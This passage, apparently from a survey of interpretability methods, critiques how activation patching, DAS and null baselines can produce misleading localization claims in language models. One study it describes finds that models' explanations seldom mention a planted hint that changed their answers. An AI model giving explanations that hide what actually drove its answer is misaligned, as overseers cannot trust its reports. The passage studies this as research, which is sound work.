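Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also flags directions that everyone considers genuine. In the toy network, Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), as the faithful one, but part of this direction is disconnected too. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, so the third neuron counts as an illusion under the proposed test.

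The 20% comes from not rescaling the remainder to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale such vectors. Rescaling restores the full effect, because (0.4·2 + 0.2·1)·0.2 = 0.2 is then divided by the squared length, which is also 0.2. They expect it to make the apparent illusion larger instead. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the supposedly genuine one. Neither version of the test identifies the illusory direction in the toy network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable there. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs instead of one, which gives the test more to distinguish directions by.

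They also explain why genuine representations should often have a disconnected part. Inputs cause activations to vary within some region of the space, and this variation need not avoid directions that later layers ignore. In the toy network, the region is the line through (1, 0, 1), along which the activation of the disconnected first neuron varies. This explanation seems correct, but they add that interchange interventions stay within the region by construction, which is true only of whole-state swaps. Other swaps can produce states outside it, such as (4, 1, 3), which is not on the line.

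Wu and colleagues also argue that the toy network has more than one correct description. They compare it to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways that both give the right answer. The three effects of 1, −1 and 1 in the table fit this description. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded much of this in an appendix. If the axes are rotated so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of them, that direction receives x and passes it on, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. The old third neuron is then a mixture of those two. Makelov and colleagues reply that the parts of a real transformer are less arbitrary. Making the MLP direction look natural would require axes that mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, although attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions.

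The rest of the reply concerns the evidence from real models.

- The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They mention a study of another model in which DAS reached an IIA of about 85%.
- A large percentage reduction in the gap can mean very little. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50% and the answer stays the same.
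- Makelov and colleagues drew conclusions from how strongly activations vary along each part of the direction, but variation doesn't establish a causal role.
- For the facts, they trained each direction on one pair and evaluated it on the same pair. It could succeed by implementing the rule "return the source's answer", and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The objection to the experiment on facts is the strongest of these, because that experiment breaks the basic rule of testing on pairs not used in the search. The conference version partly accepts this objection, saying that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits to a small dataset. It still uses the word "illusion", and its authors include Atticus Geiger, who also signed the reply.

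The objection about percentages is weaker than it looks. GPT-2's average gap is about 3.3, so it assigns the right name roughly 27 times the probability of the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of this gap would lower the ratio to about 6, which is a real change even though the right name usually still ranks higher. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several heads normally contribute to this task, so a single component that removes half of the gap is important, and three such components would change the answer. Still, the MLP's IIA was only 4.2%, so a researcher who judged it by IIA alone would not have pursued it.

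Wu and colleagues largely agree about the facts. When they repeated the experiment, they obtained an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they too locate the order of the names in the residual stream at layer 8. The output of the attention heads in that layer scored 48%, but no single head scored above zero, so several heads seem to share the information. Wu and colleagues also expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common.

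The remaining disagreement is partly about the purpose of a localization claim. Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts of the network produce its behavior on ordinary prompts. For that purpose, a direction that works only because the experimenter has separated two canceling effects is the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues would find a convincing example of such a direction interesting as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network can do whether or not it normally does it.

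The disagreement is also partly factual, because the MLP might contain two signals about the names that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any particular layer, but they find it implausible that every MLP between a writer and a reader would contain such a pair. The result with the random MLP supports their view. Its weights contain nothing learned about names, so a successful swap there can't be evidence of structure learned in training.

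### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues ask more generally when an abnormal state matters. They first measured how common such states are for three kinds of intervention: shifting activations by the average difference between two groups, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They measured the ordinary distance between natural and altered vectors, as well as the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of activations into the other if each were a pile of earth. They compared this with the distance between natural activations and other natural activations. All three interventions exceeded that baseline, so the altered states differ from normal ones, but the conclusions drawn from them could still be correct.

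A departure is harmless if the later computation ignores it. Formally, if ψ is that computation and X a set of activations, the harmless changes are

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{\,v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\,\}$$

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, as in the toy network. They also use the term for changes in behavior that the experiment doesn't reveal. For example, a swap might produce the right answer on the tested sums but change how the model responds in another context.

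Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. In the toy network, with a base of 3 and a source of 5, swapping the third neuron gives (3, 0, 5), and swapping the suspicious direction gives (4, 1, 3). Neither is a normal state, but both differ from the normal state for an input of 5, (5, 0, 5), only in ways that the output ignores. Both are therefore harmless if the claim is just that the network now responds as it would to 5. But if the claim is that this signal normally travels through the swapped neurons, the second state is a problem, because it uses a neuron that is otherwise always 0. Grant and colleagues similarly say that a change can be harmless to a whole matrix multiplication but harmful to claims about the individual products inside it.

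Judging by distance alone would have led to the wrong conclusion here. The distance to the nearest normal state is 1.41 for (3, 0, 5) and only 1.22 for (4, 1, 3).

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with an added term, the Counterfactual Latent loss, which encourages altered activations to stay close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this loss reduced the divergence of activations altered by Boundless DAS without changing the interventions' accuracy. A modified version penalizes divergence only along the dimensions that affect behavior. On synthetic tasks, interventions trained with this version worked better on inputs unlike those used in training.

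The method therefore did not reduce accuracy in the language model. However, the original loss penalizes all divergence, including the harmless kind, so it could steer the search away from a good subspace whose swaps create odd values in dimensions the rest of the network doesn't use. It also adds another objective to a search that already has a lot of freedom. And a state that is close to normal can still activate a dormant neuron slightly, which matters if the later layers are sensitive to it. Grant and colleagues present the loss as a first step.

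### Is a normal state required?

Requiring every intervention to leave the network in a normal state would be too strict. It would rule out changing the carry while the digits stay the same, which is the experiment that distinguishes the carry from the digits. It would also rule out swapping the third neuron in the toy network, because the first and third neurons are equal on every input.

Using a state the network normally produces is not enough to show that a variable has been localized. Replacing the whole vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo uses a real activation, but the change isn't specific to one variable. Normal replacements can also cause unusual behavior later in the network, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured.

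An abnormal state is therefore best treated as a reason to run further tests. Swapping the whole component that contains the direction is often the most informative test. If that has no effect, as in GPT-2's MLP, the researcher has to explain why swapping the direction alone does. Removing the disconnected part is a useful second check, although the toy network shows that the result can be misleading. Recording the component's output before and after the swap is more direct, because it can reveal a signal that is absent on ordinary prompts.

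A dormant pathway, which the model never uses by itself, may work perfectly well for controlling the model's answers. But someone who wants to report where GPT-2 stores the order of two names could end up naming an MLP when random weights in that MLP could have produced the same result.

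## Comparing the result with other directions in the same network

Suppose swapping a two-dimensional subspace removes the carry from Llama's answer on 40% of sums. Whether 40% is a lot depends on how often swapping other subspaces of the same network has the same effect. If swapping a subspace unrelated to carrying removes the carry on 35% of sums, most of the result comes from something else. The researcher therefore needs a matched null and has to decide how closely it should resemble the subspace under test. A difference between the two rules out more rival explanations when they resemble each other more closely.

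### Random subspaces and subspaces for other concepts

The least demanding comparison is with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. It tests whether almost any intervention in the same layer would have changed the output.

The formula for swaps in the network with three hidden neurons also holds approximately in larger networks. If Δ is the difference between the source's activation and the base's, and w is the amount by which the output rises per unit increase in each coordinate, swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by about

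$$\text{effect}(d) \approx (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

and swapping the whole state changes it by about w·Δ. The average effect over all random directions in a D-dimensional space is w·Δ/D. In BERT-base, with 768 dimensions, that is 0.13% of the whole state's effect. A learned direction with only 5% of the whole state's effect would still beat this average by a factor of 38.

Results for individual random directions vary widely around their average, so comparing against only one is not enough. The same is true when researchers compare components instead of directions. In one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, a single randomly chosen component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

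A more demanding comparison uses a subspace that the network uses for another concept. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ran both comparisons in Mistral-7B. Their autoencoder learns groups, which are subspaces instead of single directions. They selected the group whose activity in layer 8 best separated month names from other tokens, then deleted the part of the prompt's hidden state in that subspace. In a second test, they added a vector from the group. They did the same for weekdays. The table shows the total probability that the model then gave to month or weekday names as the next token.

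| Intervention | Before | Selected group | Same concept | Different concept | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing months | 86.1% | 40.9% | 85.9% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Adding months (double strength) | 5.6% | 78.7% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Removing weekdays | 90.0% | 45.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Adding weekdays (double strength) | 5.0% | 80.1% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% |

The random control makes it unlikely that deleting just any subspace would lower the probability of a month. The "different concept" control is more informative because the weekday group is a working part of the model: deleting it halves the probability of weekdays but hardly affects months. (The "same concept" control is presumably another group that responds to the same names.)

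The measure adds up the probabilities of all the month names, so it can support a claim about predicting *a* month, but not a claim that the group determines *which* month. The deletion controls may also have been too easy to beat. The random vectors in the addition test had the same length as the real one, but deleting a subspace removes only the part of the state that lies in it. A random six-dimensional subspace of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions contains on average 0.15% of the state's squared length, so deleting it would almost always have little effect.

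### Directions that match the network's geometry

Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a site has 100 dimensions, with a variance of 50 in two of them and 1 in the rest. The variance along a uniformly random direction is about 2. If the researcher instead draws a direction from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, it tends to point toward the two high-variance dimensions, and the variance along it averages about 21. Interventions along such a direction therefore change the state much more than interventions along a uniformly random one, as interventions along a learned direction usually do. If the learned direction still has a larger effect than directions drawn this way, the reason can't just be that it points where activations vary a lot.

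This null doesn't account for the procedure that found the learned direction. Fitting a direction to differences between prompts may produce one that affects the output even if the labels are meaningless. To test this, the researcher scrambles the labels, fits a new direction the same way, and repeats the intervention.

### A direction that beat one null and failed another

Eftekharizadeh's study of models' explanations used both nulls. The models were given multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence attributing a particular wrong option to a domain expert. In the three main models, this hint raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but at most 6.4% of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned the hint. The experiments test whether the computation that produces the explanation is still sensitive to which option the hint named.

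The study recorded the activation at the last token before the answer under two hints, one naming option X and one naming another wrong option X′. It assigned a vector β to each option and used least squares to fit the difference between the two activations:

$$h(X') - h(X) \approx \beta_{X'} - \beta_X$$

In Llama-3.2-3B, these vectors explained 95% of the variance on held-out questions (R² = 0.95), so the named option was almost perfectly recoverable.

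The necessity test erases the state's component along the fitted direction and measures how far the prediction for the first word of the explanation moves toward the prediction under the other hint. A score of 100% would mean that erasing the component had as much effect as changing the hint. The shuffled-label null came from randomly relabeling the options of each training question and refitting the vectors. Each null had three random draws.

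| Direction erased in Llama-3.2-3B | Effect | Size of the edit relative to the learned direction's |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.28% | 1 |
| Geometry-matched | −0.10%, −0.03%, −0.07% | about 1.9 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.18%, 0.22%, 0.17% | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The learned direction had a larger effect than the geometry-matched one in all three draws, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. But the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the learned direction's effect. The claim therefore failed the criterion set in advance, which required a null to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. With only the geometry-matched comparison, the study could have reported a direction with near-perfect recoverability and a specific causal effect.

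This failure may be weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. Scrambling changes the labels, but the refitted vectors are still combinations of the same activation differences, all of which came from changing the hint. Most of those differences lie in the space that the original option vectors span, which has at most six dimensions for seven options. The shuffled-label direction probably lies mostly in that space too, so erasing it would remove part of the information about which option the hint named. The signs in the table fit this reading, since the shuffled-label direction moved the prediction the same way as the learned one and the geometry-matched direction moved it the opposite way. The result shows that the direction fitted to a particular pair of options has little advantage over the shuffled ones. A researcher could test whether the whole space matters by erasing all of it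 and comparing the effect with that of erasing a geometry-matched subspace of the same size.

Shuffling can also make a null too easy to beat. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) looked for autoencoder features that track a physical quantity across space and time in networks that solve physics equations. They shuffled the quantity's values 500 times and each time recorded the best correlation with any of 512 features, so the null correctly included the same search as the real comparison. The real correlations were more than ten standard deviations above the null's mean. But physical quantities and the network's activations both vary smoothly, while a shuffled quantity is noise, so a smooth feature could beat this null without tracking the quantity. Shifting the values along space or time would preserve their smoothness and make a better null.

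### Equal directions, unequal edits

The last column of the table matters because directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. Erasing a direction v changes the state h by |h·v|, which depends on how much of h lies along v. In Llama-3.2-3B, the learned direction beat the geometry-matched one with an edit only about half as large, so a larger edit doesn't explain its advantage. A larger edit doesn't explain why the shuffled-label direction did well either.

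The study's only positive result is harder to interpret because the swaps it compares differed in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other models, erasing the learned direction had no clear effect. But replacing the state's value along that direction with the value from the run with the other hint passed the criterion against both nulls in all three draws. The same swap along the shuffled-label direction produced only 16% to 23% of the effect, and along the geometry-matched direction only 1% to 4%. However, the learned-direction swap also changed the state nearly three times as much as the shuffled-label swap and about twelve times as much as the geometry-matched swap.

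If effects grow in proportion to edit size, correcting for edit size would raise the shuffled-label direction's share to between 40% and 65%, a range that includes the limit of one half. This estimate is rough because it combines average effects with median edit sizes. Whether to make the correction is also debatable, because the two hints should produce very different values along a direction that encodes the named option, so a larger edit is partly expected from the right direction. The effect itself was 0.05% of the effect of changing the hint, and the contrast also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer.

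Neither result recurred in the study's other models. The learned direction had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and the clearest effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the hint, although the named option was just as recoverable in both models.

A patch of whole components also needs a null, and the natural choice is a patch from a different source. Eftekharizadeh copied the states of selected components from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the prediction by 0.194 when the source had the original hint and by 0.189 when it had the other hint. Eftekharizadeh traced the similarity to copied activations that had landed on the wrong tokens. After correction, the part of the effect that depended on the hint was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Reporting only the 0.194 would have presented an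 alignment error as a transfer of information about the hint.

### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

Researchers also use arbitrary labels to measure how much a method can learn through flexibility alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task for probes, which assigns a random label to each word type. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 95% on the control task has a selectivity of only 2 percentage points.

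CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, extends this to interventions. It has 29 grammar tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural subject. A method scores well if swapping in the source's value along its direction greatly raises the odds of the source's next word over the base's. The benchmark then subtracts the method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. In the carry example, a researcher could train a direction to make the model output one unrelated word for sums with a carry and another for sums without. If that also works, success on the real task is weaker evidence that the direction represents the carry, because the training can succeed even with arbitrary outputs.

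The subtraction greatly reduces DAS's advantage over whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate from the published scores that DAS's effect is a median of two to three times as large. For selectivity, the median ratio ranges from 0.52 to 1.70 across nine model sizes and exceeds 1 only in the two smallest models. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Arora and colleagues suggest that much of DAS's higher score comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

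A control task adjusts the score for a whole task, but it doesn't show how much of the effect at a particular layer and token comes from the network.

### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Patching a direction can have a larger effect, even though the whole state includes whatever lies along that direction. This happened with the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

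The formula for the effect of a direction explains how this is possible. For any complete set of directions d₁, …, d_D at right angles to one another,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D}(w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta$$

To first order, ignoring curvature in how the output responds to the state, the effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one direction can exceed the effect of the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

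The network with three hidden neurons is linear, so the formula is exact there, with Δ = (1, 0, 1) and w = (0, 2, 1) for a source one unit larger than the base. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big) = \tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{10}\big)\approx 2.08$$

while swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. The best direction is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between the directions of Δ and w, and the two remaining directions together have an effect of −1.08. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, swapping the whole state gives 5, as it should, but swapping along the best direction gives about 7.2.

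The best direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it activates the dormant neuron. The network has only one variable, so the difference can't come from leaving out another variable that interferes. Comparing effect sizes won't reveal every misleading direction, though, because the mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole state.

More generally, if θ is the angle between the change in the state and the direction that the output responds to, the largest possible effect relative to the whole state's is

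$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big)$$

At an angle of 0°, a single direction can't have a larger effect than the whole state. In the toy network the angle is about 72°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7° at the final layer of real language models, in tasks with two possible answers. At that median angle, the formula gives a single direction a maximum effect of about 3.3 times that of the whole state.

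### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the predicted word becomes more probable. This loss therefore rewards a direction for having a larger effect even after that effect matches the whole state's. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS with different objectives from the same starting directions.

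The first test used the last layer's output at the last token, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Only the conversion into word scores follows, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. Patching along a direction learned with cross-entropy had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole state's, depending on the model. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the prompt, with a squared penalty for overshooting or undershooting, gave a median distance from the target of 3.0%.

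Earlier in the network, they compared cross-entropy DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them (90%). When they set the squared penalty's target to the effect of whole-state patching at each site, the learned effects followed it closely (a fitted line had a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of 0.00). When they set the target to the effect of replacing the whole prompt, the learned directions again tended to have larger effects than whole-state patching.

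One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples is the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review has the opposite sentiment. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, while swapping along the DAS direction had 86%. The direction worked largely by making the last word attend more to "cherished". When they held all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, nearly all of the DAS direction's excess effect over whole-state copying disappeared. Across all the sites, holding the patterns fixed removed 58% of the excess, while whole-state copying kept 90% of its effect.

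These experiments are good evidence that the objective controls the size of a learned effect, but they don't show that an objective aimed at the whole state's effect finds the right direction. In the toy network, the third neuron and the misleading mixture both match the whole state exactly, so they score equally well on this objective. The first-order theory is much less accurate inside the network than at the last layer. It predicted which sites would have a larger excess only moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.62), and at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites.

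### What this changes in published results

CausalGym ranks DAS first among seven methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the token positions of base and source in the wrong order, which matters for 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 published combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

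They corrected the code and reran the 19 affected tasks at five model sizes. Probes and simple differences between class averages then scored close to whole-state patching, but DAS still exceeded whole-state patching on every task at every size. To test whether DAS led because it was better at finding the right part of the sentence, they measured whole-state patching in the region where DAS scored best in each layer. There, DAS exceeded whole-state patching by 1.02 to 1.08 times the total gap between the two methods. DAS therefore led because it had larger effects than the whole state at the same places.

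Some of the benchmark's conclusions still hold. In one model, CausalGym had inferred a path through the network for words such as "ever", which need an earlier word such as "no". Whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same path. In another case, a published direction for sentiment had scored 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%, but the excess may just be noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment, they obtained 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%.

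Measuring interchange intervention accuracy instead of effect size can hide the problem but doesn't remove it. If whole-state patching gives the predicted answer on every pair, a learned direction can't score higher, even if it moves the output further. If whole-state patching fails on some pairs, the direction's larger effect can raise its accuracy. DAS was significantly more accurate at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where it had a larger effect, with a median accuracy of 33% compared with 16% for the whole state.

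### A check for individual sites

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things alongside a learned effect: the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the ratio of the learned effect to the whole-state effect, and the learned effect with attention held fixed. If the ratio is reliably above 1, the excess should not count as stronger evidence for the site. If whole-state patching has no reliable effect, the learned effect isn't evidence that the network uses the site.

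A site may seem inactive by itself but still matter in combination with another, as in the AND network. The check therefore measures whole-state patching in its "best context", meaning the larger of the site's effect alone and the effect it adds when the experimenter also patches one other region of the same layer. All of this takes at most five patched runs per test pair. The table gives the results for the movie review as multiples of the effect of replacing the review.

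| Site | Learned direction | Whole state, best context | Ratio | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last token, final layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | not meaningful | 0.01 |

In layers 2 and 8, the learned effect at "sweet" does not exceed what the network transmits through that word. A researcher who looked only at the first column would pick "cherished" as the strongest site before the last token, although the whole state there has little influence. The site at "I" is one of 4,300 where DAS had a significant effect and whole-state patching did not, even in its best context. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04).

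Whole-state patching is a fair reference only if copying the whole state should produce the predicted answer. It should in these tasks, because the predicted answer is the source's next word, but it usually shouldn't for the carry. With 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source, the causal model predicts 32, while copying the whole state late in the network gives 77. A subspace that holds only the carry should then score higher than the whole state. Researchers can still use the reference if they choose a source such as 13+25 and measure only the leading digit, which should be 3 whether the swap transfers the carry or everything. The reference also misses effects that need three or more regions together, so the network may still use a site with a low value.

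Both this study and Eftekharizadeh's are 2026 preprints, and neither includes an independent replication. The algebra doesn't need replication, and the finding about objectives at the last layer already covers 14 models. The results inside the network come mainly from six models with at most about a billion parameters and cover only one-dimensional directions. The shuffled-label result has weaker support because it comes from one model with one kind of hint.

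### Does a larger effect mean a cleaner variable?

CausalGym treats a larger effect as a sign of success. Arora and colleagues wrote that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". This view is reasonable because a whole activation contains many variables, and some of those that change between base and source may push the output the wrong way. A direction that isolates the intended variable would leave them out and have a larger effect than the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues likewise judged their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small to be highly faithful to the model's computation, even though it had a larger effect than the whole activation.

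Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that a larger effect doesn't require such isolation, and the toy network proves this. But their theorem shows only that the other directions must counteract the effect, not why they do. Interference from a second variable is one possible reason, so whether it explains the excess in real models is an empirical question.

They tested this explanation on CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the source changes both the noun and its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". If the change of noun were pushing the output back, the excess should shrink when only the number changes. With pairs that changed only the number, the excess remained in all 84 combinations of model and task. Across models, the median effect ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times the whole state's effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 for the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.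 This is convincing evidence against interference for grammatical number, with one small reservation, which is that the pairs can't separate number from the plural form of the word. It doesn't rule out interference in tasks where a swap changes many things at once, such as replacing Paris with Tokyo.

The objective also affects how to interpret comparisons between newer methods. Arad and colleagues report several alignment maps that score higher than DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the score alone doesn't show whether such a map finds the variable more accurately or just has a larger excess.

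None of this is a problem for steering a model, since a direction that moves the output further is more useful whatever the reason. But anyone who attributes the excess to a cleaner variable should be able to name the variable that interferes. If they are right, the excess should disappear when they build pairs that hold the interfering variable constant.

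## Comparing the result with untrained networks

Random directions and shuffled labels test a result on the trained network. A researcher can also apply the same method to an untrained one. To check the carry result, she fills Llama's architecture with random weights, like those it had before training, and repeats the analysis with the same prompts, causal model and search. An untrained network can't add, so it can't be using a carry. If the search still finds a subspace where swaps turn 42 into 32, the search itself must have produced much of that effect.

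Random weights scramble the prompt but rarely erase it, so an untrained network's activations for 17+25 differ from those for 18+25. A method flexible enough to work out the carry from the scrambled digits can therefore succeed even before the network is trained.

### From saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most for a prediction. Some of the maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the model's weights. Others soon found that probes could recover linguistic information with high accuracy from randomized embeddings. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The problem also affects interventions, since Geiger and colleagues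 had already obtained some above-chance results when they applied DAS to random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar 2009 neuroscience study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers deliberately left out a correction for testing many locations at once, so standard analyses found locations in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

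Its own example is a BERT model with random weights, given 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicts this better than chance. Correcting for the number of components would probably remove the correlations. The probe's above-chance accuracy is harder to dismiss, because an untrained network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with positive reviews. A probe's accuracy on a trained BERT should therefore be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one.

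### How a map can fit any algorithm

For interchange interventions, the risk depends on the alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the risk is unavoidable if the map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, each layer has a map with which every interchange intervention on the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

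1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector makes the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
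5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm's result. Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, and the map writes the whole prompt into both of them, so that 17+25 becomes (0.1725, 0.1725) and 30+47 becomes (0.3047, 0.3047). The researcher declares that the first coordinate is the carry. Copying it from the source, 30+47, to the base, 17+25, gives (0.3047, 0.1725). No prompt produces this pair, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation vector. The pair also identifies both prompts, which determine the causal model's prediction, 32. The inverse map can therefore send the pair to a vector from which the later layers output 32. An unused vector of this kind is always available, because there are only countably many pairs and uncountably many vectors that lead to any given answer.

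The same trick works for an absurd algorithm that subtracts the second number from the first and then adds the second number twice. For 17 + 25, it gives 17 − 25 + 50 = 42, the correct sum. If we replace the difference with the one from 30 + 47, which is −17, the prediction becomes −17 + 50 = 33. A different map sends the same pair, (0.3047, 0.1725), to a vector that produces 33. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100% in the same layer of the same network.

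Requiring normal states doesn't block this construction. The inverse map can't use the exact activations of ordinary prompts, because it needs those for runs without a swap. But if the network clearly prefers 32 as the answer to 15+17, vectors extremely close to its activation on that prompt will usually give 32 as well. The map can use one of those vectors instead, and a penalty on its distance from normal states would be very small.

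A rotation can't do any of this, because it turns every vector in the same way and can't treat one pair of prompts as a special case. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to standard DAS.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer. They acknowledge that the third can fail, since some language models can never rank certain words first. The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so experiments are needed to find out whether flexible maps also work on those.

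### What happened in networks with random weights

A map for real experiments has to be invertible and trainable. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible network, which splits a vector into two halves, u and v, and changes each half by an amount that depends on the other:

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u')$$

F and G can be any small networks, because subtracting G(u′) from v′ recovers v, and subtracting F(v) from u′ then recovers u. Stacking more of these layers makes the map more flexible.

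Their first task, taken from the original DAS paper, was to compare two pairs of objects, and the network was an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons. The second was the Mary and John task, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was again the order of the names, and they swapped half of the dimensions in the middle layer. A third task combined three equality tests with "and" and "or".

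| Task, with random weights | Map | IIA | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of objects | Most flexible non-linear map | Over 80% | 50% |
| Three equality tests | Non-linear | Often over 80% | About 50% |
| Order of two names | Eight-layer non-linear map | Near 100% | 50% |
| Order of two names, new names in the test | Non-linear | Low | 50% |

The paper doesn't state chance levels, but each task has two possible answers. In the first task, each equality holds half of the time, so guessing scores 50%. In the second, the answers are the two names. In the third, the swap should change the answer in half of the pairs, so a network that solves the task but is unaffected by the swap scores 50%. The figure for the first task is the best of five runs, so a typical run may score lower.

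A network that gets the ordinary sentences wrong about half of the time can still score near 100%, because the inverse map can produce a state that leads to the predicted answer after a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. A researcher can check for this by using the same prompt as both base and source. The state then stays the same whatever the map is, so an untrained network's accuracy falls back to chance. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy is also a warning that the map may be producing the predicted answers.

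In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, performance on the task began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of a linear map rose along with performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model, while the IIA of the eight-layer map was near 100% at every step, including step 0. A researcher could therefore use the linear map, but not the eight-layer map, to tell a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

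Flexible maps also removed the differences between layers. In the trained MLP, the equality variables were easy to find with linear maps in the first two layers but much harder to find in the third. The original DAS experiments had shown the same pattern, and such differences support a claim about location. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. IIA alone can't distinguish whether the third layer still holds the variables in a form that a rotation can't isolate or the map recomputes them from whatever remains of the input.

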